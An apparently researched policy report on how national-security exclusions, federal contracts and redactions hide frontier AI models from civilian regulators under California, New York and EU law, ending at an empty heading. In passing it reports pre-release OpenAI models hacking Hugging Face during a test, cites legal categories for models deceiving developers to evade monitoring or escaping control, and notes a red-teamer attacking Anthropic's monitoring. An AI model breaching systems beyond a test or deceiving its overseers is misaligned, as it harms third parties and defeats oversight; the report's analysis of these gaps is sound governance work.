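# National-security exemptions and classified work as blind spots in the oversight of AI developers

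## What civilian overseers see of AI developers, and how classification limits it

National-security exemptions are legal rules that remove an AI model, a use of it, a document or a contract from required oversight. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these companies' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. The European Union regulates them through its AI Act. The civilian overseers who check on these companies are regulators, state offices, courts and auditors outside the military and intelligence agencies.

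The same companies also supply armies and intelligence services. Their models are dual-use, meaning the same model can serve civilian, military and intelligence purposes, so an exemption for espionage can cover a model that also drafts office emails. Some of the government work is classified, so the law restricts information about it to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their jobs.

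### Frontier developers and their models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes any later training that the developer adds, so a modified version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

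Training first produces a base model, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Further training turns the base model into derivative models, such as one that refuses dangerous requests, a smaller and cheaper one, and a "helpful-only" one that complies with any request and that researchers keep for testing. A released model is one that the public or paying customers can use. Internal use is the developer's use of its own models, released or not, for instance to write code, run experiments or help train the next model.

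Developers' internal models are usually ahead of their public ones, but the gap varies a lot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-4 was internal to OpenAI for roughly six months and Claude Mythos Preview was internal to Anthropic for six weeks or more. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview to a few cybersecurity partners and planned no general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently. One such model, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of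 the Riemann hypothesis, which outsiders know about because Anthropic showed them.

A model that only a government customer can use fits awkwardly into this scheme. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. A model that also runs at an intelligence agency doesn't meet that definition, even though the public can't see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or producing training data, regardless of who else may have access. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, and makes no exception for government agencies. On its face, the state law would therefore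 cover a government-only model, unless something else in the law or the contract prevented it.

A capable undisclosed model is a concern partly because nobody outside can catch its accidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, reported a security breach, and about a week later OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The first report came from the victim, an outside company. On an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or to the developer's own systems, the damage would more likely stay inside, and outsiders would be less likely to hear of it. Charnock and colleagues also count concentration of power within labs among the concerns about internal models. Whoever controls a model well ahead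 of the public ones can use it for hacking or research that nobody else can match, and secrecy leaves fewer people in a position to object.

### How an overseer learns that a model exists

Civilian overseers learn about AI developers mostly from what the developers themselves disclose. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to post a safety framework on its website. When the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. It does not have to publish this report for a model that stays in the lab.

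Confidential filings fill part of that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't get these summaries through a records request, and the office doesn't get the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California's law nor New York's nearly identical one provides a way to verify what the developer wrote. A large developer can, however, be penalized up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The summaries describe risk assessments, not the developer's full list of models. The safety framework has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines "extensively."

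After an incident, developers have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI models' hack, and the law's definition seems to explain why. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

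Audits are largely voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require it to give any particular assessor access. When developers do give access, it can be very useful. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

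A regulator can also ask for information. The EU's rules allow requests for further documentation, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because the regulator has to know what to ask for and from whom, and for a model in internal use that knowledge normally comes from the developer. New York partly addresses this by making large developers register every two years, which gives the state a list of companies but not of their models. Otherwise, regulators depend on employees who speak up, and SB 53's special protection covers only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents.

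All of this assumes a developer that is free to talk. With classified work, even a willing one may not be.

### Who may see classified information

In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classification. The initial decision to classify information rests with the President, the Vice President, agency heads, or officials to whom they have delegated the authority, not with companies. A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need secrecy must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

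The official can't classify just anything. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. It must fall into one of eight categories, among them intelligence methods, military plans, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the expected damage sets the level:

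- **Confidential:** damage to national security.
- **Secret:** serious damage.
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage.

(A confidential filing with a Californian office is a different thing. State law keeps it private, but it has no classification level.)

Whether an AI model can be classified depends largely on its link to government. A derivative model that a company trained for an agency on secret reports probably meets the test, as do the agency's own test results, but a base model that the company trained for itself probably does not, however dangerous it may be. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so, so a developer's engineer could write a safety memo that the company's civilian regulator is not allowed to read. An agency can also classify a compilation of unclassified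 facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard. A list of which agencies run which models might qualify.

The Atomic Energy Act regulates nuclear research more strictly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a possible precedent for classifying AI research done outside government. They expect such a scheme to face a serious constitutional obstacle, because courts presume that this kind of restraint on speech is unlawful.

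A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency head or a delegate must find them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know the particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. According to a briefing for cleared employees posted on The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, the holder of the information is responsible for confirming the requester's identity, clearance and need to know.

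Special access programmes restrict access further. Normally, only the President, the heads of five departments, the Director of National Intelligence and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, the official creating it must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules for its classification level aren't enough. The number of people with access is supposed to be reasonably small. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may even limit access at the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that oversees the classification system, to its director.

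Even if a statute requires a developer to give a regulator any safety record it demands, the executive branch still decides whether the regulator's inspectors are eligible for access to classified records and whether they need to know what those records contain. According to IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order*, the Supreme Court has repeatedly said in passing that the President's authority over classified information comes primarily from the Constitution and exists apart from any grant by Congress. The Court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit that authority, and a state legislature is presumably in a weaker position than Congress to do so.

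Classification rules allow an agency to share information but leave the decision to the agency. It can find an outside inspector eligible for access, pass information outside the executive branch under equivalent protection, and, in an emergency that threatens life, tell people who have no clearance.

There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a record of which attacks a model fails to detect would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues accept the same point for ordinary commercial safeguards, and would give the public a summary while keeping the details for regulators and trusted third parties. The Obama administration's order prohibits classification to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But its procedure for challenging improper classification is only for people who already hold the information lawfully, which excludes an overseer who has never seen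 the document.

### Four ways national security can take a model out of view

A law can place certain purposes outside a regulator's authority, as Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does for systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer might, for example, adapt its chatbot to rank targets for an army and supply that version to nobody else. If a civilian regulator asked how the company tested that version, the company could reply that the law doesn't apply.

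SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose an intelligence agency orders a version of a model for breaking into foreign networks, under a contract that forbids the developer to mention it. State law requires a public report, but the contract prohibits one, so no report appears. The agency and the developer make that decision between them, and the overseer may never have read the contract.

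*The developer redacts its own filings.* Suppose a company publishes forty pages on a new model but, citing national security, blacks out the two pages on how well the model finds flaws in power-grid software. The company initially decides what to redact, and it can do so even if no official has classified anything.

*The government's own review is secret.* Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified process to benchmark the hacking abilities of advanced models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. For example, a security agency could spend a month testing a model, discover that it can take over hospital networks, and agree on a fix with the developer. That inspection would be serious, possibly better than any civilian office could manage, but the health regulator would not be told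 about the flaw or the fix.

### Existence, contents and use

"Hiding a model" can mean different things. An overseer may not know that the model exists. The overseer may know that it exists but not know its weights, test results and safeguards, or what it can do. Or the overseer may know the model well, including its published test scores, while what an agency does with it stays secret.

Redaction mostly conceals contents, and readers can at least see that something has been removed. A secret review conceals what the government found, often about a model that will soon be in wide use. Exclusions and contracts can conceal even a model's existence, since an exclusion lets the developer stay silent about it and a contract can require silence. This is the most serious of the three kinds of concealment, because overseers can press for a cleared inspector, go to court or complain to a legislature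 only if they know that something is missing.

A regulator may have read every public report on a base model and still not know that a version without the refusals is running on a classified network. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how each internal model relates to the public ones, including whether it belongs to the same family or is a fine-tuned or distilled variant, partly because outsiders can then infer what safety training it probably had. That inference would be wrong if the developer had deliberately undone the safety training, so an overseer would also need to know what changed.

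## The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security uses

The EU's AI Act gives civilian overseers stronger powers over frontier developers than the American state laws do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Article 2(3) of the Act seems to exempt military, defence and national-security uses from all of these powers, but its main rule mentions only AI systems, not AI models.

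The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Under *Recital 97*, a model isn't a system until somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) The rules for systems depend mainly on what people use the systems for. The Act bans some uses and puts heavy duties on others, such as hiring and policing. The rules for models, in Chapter V, depend mostly on how general and capable the model is.

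### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24 covers systems that also serve other purposes.

If a company makes a program that finds people in drone footage and sells it only to an army, the Act doesn't apply. If the company also sells it to the police, it must make the program comply with the Act, because law enforcement isn't an excluded purpose. The army's use still falls outside the Act. The same is true if the army buys a version built for mountain rescue, whether or not anyone modifies it first. If the army lends its own version to a flood-relief service for a month, the Act applies to that month's use.

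The word "exclusively" therefore limits suppliers but hardly affects military users. A supplier with even one civilian customer for a system has to meet the civilian rules for it, while the military user never does. A regulator can check the dual-use product that a company sells, but not how a defence ministry uses it.

Under Recital 24, a body that uses a military AI system for a civilian purpose such as flood relief must ensure that the system complies with the Act, unless it already does. This can be difficult because the body may not have the system's training records or the clearance to read them.

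The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private company that runs a system for an intelligence agency is treated the same as the agency. Agencies buy much of their software, and an exclusion limited to public bodies would push them to build it all themselves. But the exclusion means that a frontier developer whose other work the AI Office supervises can do work for these agencies that the office has no authority to examine.

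Under Article 2(3), the Act also doesn't apply in areas outside EU law and doesn't affect the member states' powers over national security. The article excludes systems that stay abroad if their output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, the Act doesn't apply to a system in Virginia that analyses satellite images if only the Polish army uses the results.

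### The treaty ground

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites this article to justify the whole exclusion. It also justifies excluding military and defence uses on the ground that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force, and excluding national security uses on the ground that the agencies have particular operational needs and are already bound by national rules.

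The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, citing the EU's separate treaty rules on foreign and security policy. The member states' governments added national security during negotiations in the Council. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a criticism of the draft, traces the addition to a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council, which cited Article 4(2). *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal commentary in French, defends the exclusion. It says the Council wanted to preserve the EU's strategic autonomy and the member states' authority over internal security, and it argues that the exclusion is justified because autonomous weapons need worldwide rather than regional rules.

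That justification is good for weapons but weaker for general-purpose models. International law has detailed rules about whom an army may attack, but hardly any about how a developer should test a language model before giving it to intelligence analysts. Article 4(2) also protects only the EU's member states, whereas the exclusion covers "national security purposes" without specifying whose, so it would seem to cover a foreign intelligence service operating a system in Europe as well.

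### Systems are excluded, but what about models?

Once a provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market, Chapter V of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

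Does a company that trains such a model only for a member state's defence ministry owe the AI Office any of this?

The Act's wording suggests that its rules for AI models still apply to a model supplied only for military, defence or national security use. Article 2(3)'s central rule excludes AI systems without mentioning models. The Act's two research exclusions cover both, so the lawmakers could have excluded models here too. Selling a model to a single customer can still count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 lists a physical copy among the ways to do so, which would seem to cover a drive of model weights delivered to a ministry.

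A company that wanted to avoid the duties could argue, for example, that it never marketed the model and only used it inside a system that it operates for the ministry. The Act uses the term "putting into service" for systems but not for models, so a model that nobody sells separately may not be covered. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds a similar argument about companies' internal models unpersuasive. Frontier companies run such models inside systems, and under Recital 97 a provider that integrates its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.

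It might also invoke the exception for models used in purely internal processes. That exception covers only processes that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties, and a ministry is a third party. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also limits the exception to models without systemic risk.

The research exclusions are more useful to the company, but only temporarily. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes two. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, so it does not cover an operational military model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes into use. A developer could therefore train and test the ministry's model for a year without the Act applying to that work. The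 ministry might extend that period somewhat by calling its first deployment a "prototype".

The company's best argument is the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which isn't limited to systems. If the AI Office demanded the source code of a model that a member state uses only for intelligence, the government would argue, with some justification, that the demand affects its powers over national security. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state refuse to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Under the literal reading, a finished military system would be exempt from the Act while the model inside it remained subject to inspection, which would defeat most of the exclusion's purpose.

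A court would probably rule for the ministry if the model had no other use. But the text could reasonably be read the other way, and then every Chapter V duty would apply, from notification to incident reports. The case for the duties is stronger when a model reaches the ministry through a contractor. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, as summarised in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the original developer keeps the model duties when another company builds the system, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

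### The AI Office's powers in late 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but did not change paragraph 3.

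This timetable makes the gap between systems and models more important. In December 2026, civilian providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to meet most of the duties that Article 2(3) lifts for military providers. The bans and transparency rules do apply, but for a frontier developer the model rules are the main part of the Act in force.

The EU AI Act's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* lets the Commission ask a model's provider for the documents that Chapter V requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including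 its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can fine a provider that refuses access.

The AI Office began using its power to request information on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

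The AI Office struggles to keep up even with AI work that isn't a military secret. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. If the AI Office can't yet verify what a company tells it about a public model, it is unlikely to discover a classified one on its own.

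### One base model with a civilian product and a classified derivative

Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. It sells an office assistant built on the model to European businesses. It also fine-tunes a copy on classified reports, removes most of the refusals, and delivers the result to a member state's defence ministry, which runs it on an air-gapped network.

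The AI Office should know the base model well. The company has to notify the Commission about it, document it and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can test it. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, it also submits a report on the model. The report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used" and the techniques the company intends to use to develop it further over the next six months (measures quoted in Pistillo).

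On a plain reading, those measures would include the defence work, at least in a line such as "further training for a government customer". A company that did not want to disclose the work could reply that the derivative is a different model. Recital 97 supports that reply, since it says that developers may fine-tune models "into new models". But the duty to assess systemic risk lasts for the entire life of the base model, and a version without refusals is clearly relevant to that risk. The report on the base model would be the best place for the Commission to start if it wanted to establish that such derivatives exist.

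The AI Office can learn more about the office assistant than it could before the summer, because the amending law made it the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve its data. While investigating the assistant, they could find documents about the ministry's version. The company would presumably object that these were outside the scope of the inspection. The amending law has no special procedure for that dispute, although it requires a national regulator to assist when an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system.

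The AI Office receives no information directly about the classified system. Article 2(3) doesn't require the company to register the system, announce that it is relying on the exclusion, or name the ministry. A leak could still reveal the system. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which Gao describes as a confidential channel for people who work with model providers, but someone who used it to describe classified work would risk prosecution under national secrecy law.

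The AI Office can infer something about the derivative from what it knows about the base model. If tests show that the base model can find software flaws, the ministry's copy probably can too. The tests can't show how the company changed the copy or what the ministry does with it.

If the customer is instead the US Department of Defense, the derivative never reaches the EU market, so the Act wouldn't apply to it even without Article 2(3). This is the more common situation, since the leading developers are mostly American. Their classified American work is outside the AI Office's reach because of geography, and the exclusion matters mainly when European governments are the customers.

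### Who decides that a purpose is exclusive?

The provider of an AI system first decides whether the exclusion applies. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and similar documents, so a provider can make this initial classification by writing "for defence use only" in the contract and the manual. The defence ministry will normally confirm the classification, and no independent body has to approve it beforehand.

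In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that the Commission and national authorities are responsible for applying the exclusion strictly until a case comes before the Court of Justice. She expects the approach to differ a lot between countries. She also thinks the exclusion may matter less in practice than critics fear, because a company that wants to serve both agencies and civilian customers would have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, and the second might not be profitable.

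That economic argument looks weak for frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports a view from the literature that running two tiers of compliance is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. A separate defence version should be cheap for the same reason, since further training costs far less than building the base model. A ministry may also pay well for a version that civilian customers can't have.

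National regulators can't provide much of a check yet. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. A regulator would need evidence of a civilian customer or a civilian use to challenge a claim of exclusive use, and competitors or former employees might supply it. If the use is entirely inside one ministry, only the ministry and its supplier have evidence either way.

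### The Court of Justice on security claims and private companies

On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases about phone and internet records. Privacy International concerned a British law that let the government order telecoms companies to hand over communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. La Quadrature du Net concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies retain such data. Governments argued that Article 4(2) put the measures outside EU law.

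The Court disagreed. It held that the EU's rules on privacy in communications apply when a state imposes duties on private companies, and that the Court can review such measures. The rules don't apply when a state gathers data entirely by itself. A government can't escape EU law merely by saying that it acted to protect national security. But a state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to keep data on all their users for a limited time, subject to independent review.

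Vogiatzoglou argues in her Verfassungsblog post that Article 2(3) conflicts with the Court's case law. The Court distinguished between purely governmental activity and activity that involves private companies, whereas the AI Act's exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the work. She regards that case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so the exclusion could be narrower than its text suggests.

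The conflict may not be that direct. The Court was interpreting a particular directive, and it explained why an older ruling on airline passenger data had reached a different result. The data-protection law in that case excluded security processing in general, regardless of who did it. Article 2(3) is much closer to that older law. A government trying to escape a rule that EU lawmakers had applied to companies is also different from lawmakers deciding not to apply a rule to them. The two judgments do not oblige the EU to regulate every private company it could. A challenge asking the Court to bring defence suppliers back under the AI Act would probably fail.

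Other parts of the Court's reasoning apply more readily to the Act. The Court reads security exceptions strictly, which should make "exclusively" hard to satisfy in a doubtful case. It also defines national security fairly narrowly, as the state's interest in preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country's basic structures or directly threaten its people. Ordinary serious crime falls under public security, which the Act covers. A ministry should therefore lose if it claims that a tool for detecting benefit fraud is a national-security system.

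The boundary is much less clear for border control or cybercrime. Vogiatzoglou points out that the Court's test depends partly on how serious and immediate a threat is, which a developer can't know when it builds a system for sale.

The case law also means that EU data-protection law can still apply when an agency's AI system uses personal data that a private company originally collected, even if the AI Act excludes the system. A data-protection authority might therefore be entitled to ask about a classified system that the AI Office has no authority over. Its questions would concern personal data, however, so it would have no reason to test whether the model can attack a power grid.

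### The critics and their answers

While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) criticised the exclusion, with support from European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other civil-liberties groups. They argued that nobody can tell in advance that a technology will serve only national security. Their example was Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for that purpose but that governments allegedly also used, and abused, in police work. The groups also warned that AI tools the Act bans, such as some forms of live facial recognition in public places, could still be used under a national-security label. They wanted governments to show that each exemption was necessary and proportionate.

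Pegasus is good evidence that governments apply the national-security label too broadly. It is a weaker guide to frontier models, because it was a purpose-built surveillance product that a specialist firm sold to states. A general-purpose model usually has a civilian version, so regulators start with more information. But a government can move such a model from counter-terrorism to ordinary policing by changing its instructions, and an outsider would be even less likely to notice.

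ECNL also argued that exempting military and intelligence systems from the Act risks putting unreliable ones where mistakes do the most harm. The Act's requirements are fairly basic. A system should be accurate, robust and secure, and should perform as specified. Soldiers and intelligence officers need those qualities at least as much as anyone else.

In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) cites Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, who argues that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. This is probably true of aircraft software and may become true of language models. But a military certifier answers to the ministry that wants the system, and the AI Office would learn nothing from the certificate unless the ministry chose to share it.

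In the same article, EDRi's Aljosa Ajanovic argued that if the Act applies only when a military system enters civilian life, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data, how they trained the models or what assumptions they built in. He overstates this a little for general-purpose models, since a regulator can test a finished model's behaviour at any time. But a regulator can't obtain records that nobody made, and the ministry may not be willing to declassify those that exist.

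The security case against inspection by EU institutions is stronger than it appears in these exchanges. Every office that holds a copy of a military model's test results is another place an enemy could steal them from. The AI Office has few evaluators, and the Commission serves 27 governments that don't share all their secrets with each other. These are good reasons to keep test results and source code from the AI Office, but weaker reasons to excuse a developer from telling it, in confidence, that an exempt derivative of a regulated model exists.

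The Commission helps pay for military AI through the European Defence Fund, which has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce. But a Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a tool for research and development and "does not go further than that". According to the article, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems once the projects end.

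### Similar exclusions outside the AI Act

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in 2024. It excludes national defence entirely. Countries that join may also exclude activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition. But the convention gives outside inspectors no right to check whether the condition is met, so in a classified programme compliance mostly depends on the government's own lawyers. Vogiatzoglou finds the treaty's exclusion especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe also oversees, applies to national security.

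Similar exclusions seem to be common. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and write that comparable carve-outs recur across the sample. They didn't count the carve-outs, and they mention them while explaining why the survey leaves out defence and national security, so the remark is better evidence that such exclusions are widespread than of their number or scope.

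In Schwab and colleagues' count of civilian rules, only the EU imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. In most of the other jurisdictions, a military exemption removes little oversight of the model itself because there was little to begin with, but in the EU it can remove a good deal. Another reason they give for leaving defence out is that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and a researcher can't distinguish an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist.

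## Federal contracts and redactions in the California and New York frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 has no general exclusion for military or intelligence work like the one in the EU AI Act, so it still covers a frontier model that a developer trains for a spy agency. But it gives way to federal contracts that conflict with it, leaves some government activity out of two key definitions, and lets developers redact what they publish. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, matches SB 53 on all of these points except that it has no provision about federal contracts.

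### Section 5(d) and federal contracts

Under Section 5(d) of SB 53, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

The sentence doesn't mention national security, so it can cover an unclassified contract with, for example, the Department of Agriculture. It can also cover a contract newer than the act, so an agency and a developer can write a conflict into their next agreement without asking the state.

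The clause is otherwise fairly narrow. Some developers may license a model to a defence contractor, which builds a system around it and sells that system to an agency. Section 5(d) doesn't seem to apply in that case, because the developer's contract is with a private company. It also doesn't cover a contract with a foreign defence ministry.

The California Legislature placed section 5(d) at the end of the act, outside the chapters added to the state's legal codes, and made it apply to "this act" as a whole. That includes the whistleblower chapter, which forbids a developer from entering into any contract that prevents its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. A federal contract with a strict secrecy term could do this, so section 5(d) seems to lift the ban when a federal agency asks for such a term.

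The employees can still go to a federal authority if the contract only forbids disclosure outside the federal government, and cleared staff have their own federal channels. Section 5(d) doesn't affect California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, because that law isn't part of SB 53. But no state law can authorise an employee to disclose classified information.

### What is a strict conflict, and who would find out?

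The act doesn't define a strict conflict, but the natural reading is that a developer can't obey both the act and the contract. The words "strictly" and "to the extent" support this reading, as does section 5, which directs courts to interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes.

On that reading, a contract that forbids the developer to reveal a model's existence conflicts with a duty to publish a report about it, but one that protects only the test results doesn't, because the developer can redact them from the report. If the contract requires the agency's consent before any publication, the developer should presumably have to ask for it, and the conflict arises only if the agency refuses. If the contract allows disclosures that the law requires, as confidentiality agreements often do, there is no conflict, even if the parties meant to keep the model secret.

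A developer could prefer a looser reading, in which any confidentiality term is enough to create a conflict. That reading would probably fail in court, but the dispute might never get there. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose or record that it is relying on section 5(d). The developer's lawyers decide whether a conflict exists, and the agency that wrote the term has no reason to object. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and he would first have to suspect that a report was missing. If he sued, the developer would have to raise the conflict as a defence, and a judge could ask to see the contract.

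There is a reasonable case for a clause of this kind. Without one, a developer might have to choose between breaching a federal contract and breaking state law, and some might turn down government work or challenge the act in court. But these risks don't explain why the act lets a developer use the exemption without telling the state. In most cases, a confidential note saying "we are withholding one report because of a federal contract" would reveal very little.

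### Lawful federal activity and supply for evaluation

Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk". To meet the definition, a risk must pass a threshold of casualties or damage and involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

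If the US military lawfully uses a model to shut down an enemy's power grid, the developer can leave the expected damage out of its risk assessments. This seems right, since a state emergency office is poorly suited to review a military operation. It is less clear whether the developer can also leave out the risk that the military's copy escapes its controls or that a foreign spy steals it. An escape or a theft isn't an activity of the federal government, so these risks should still count, but a developer could argue that they arise from the government's lawful use. The developer is the first to decide whether they do, and it may have only the agency's assurance that the use is lawful.

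Amendments added the exclusion to the bill, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the act covers, and instead had the state's technology department send recommendations to the Legislature.

The definition of "deploy", which determines when a transparency report is due, also has an exception. Supplying a model to a third party doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception is useful for civilian safety because, without it, a company that lent an unreleased model to outside testers would have to publish a report at once, and might not lend it.

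The same exception fits government prototypes, a common way for American agencies to buy AI. An agency that spends three months testing whether a model can translate intercepted calls is evaluating it, but if its analysts then rely on the translations every day, they are using it, even if the contract is still for a "prototype". Only the agency and the developer are likely to know when the evaluation turned into use.

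### Redacted documents

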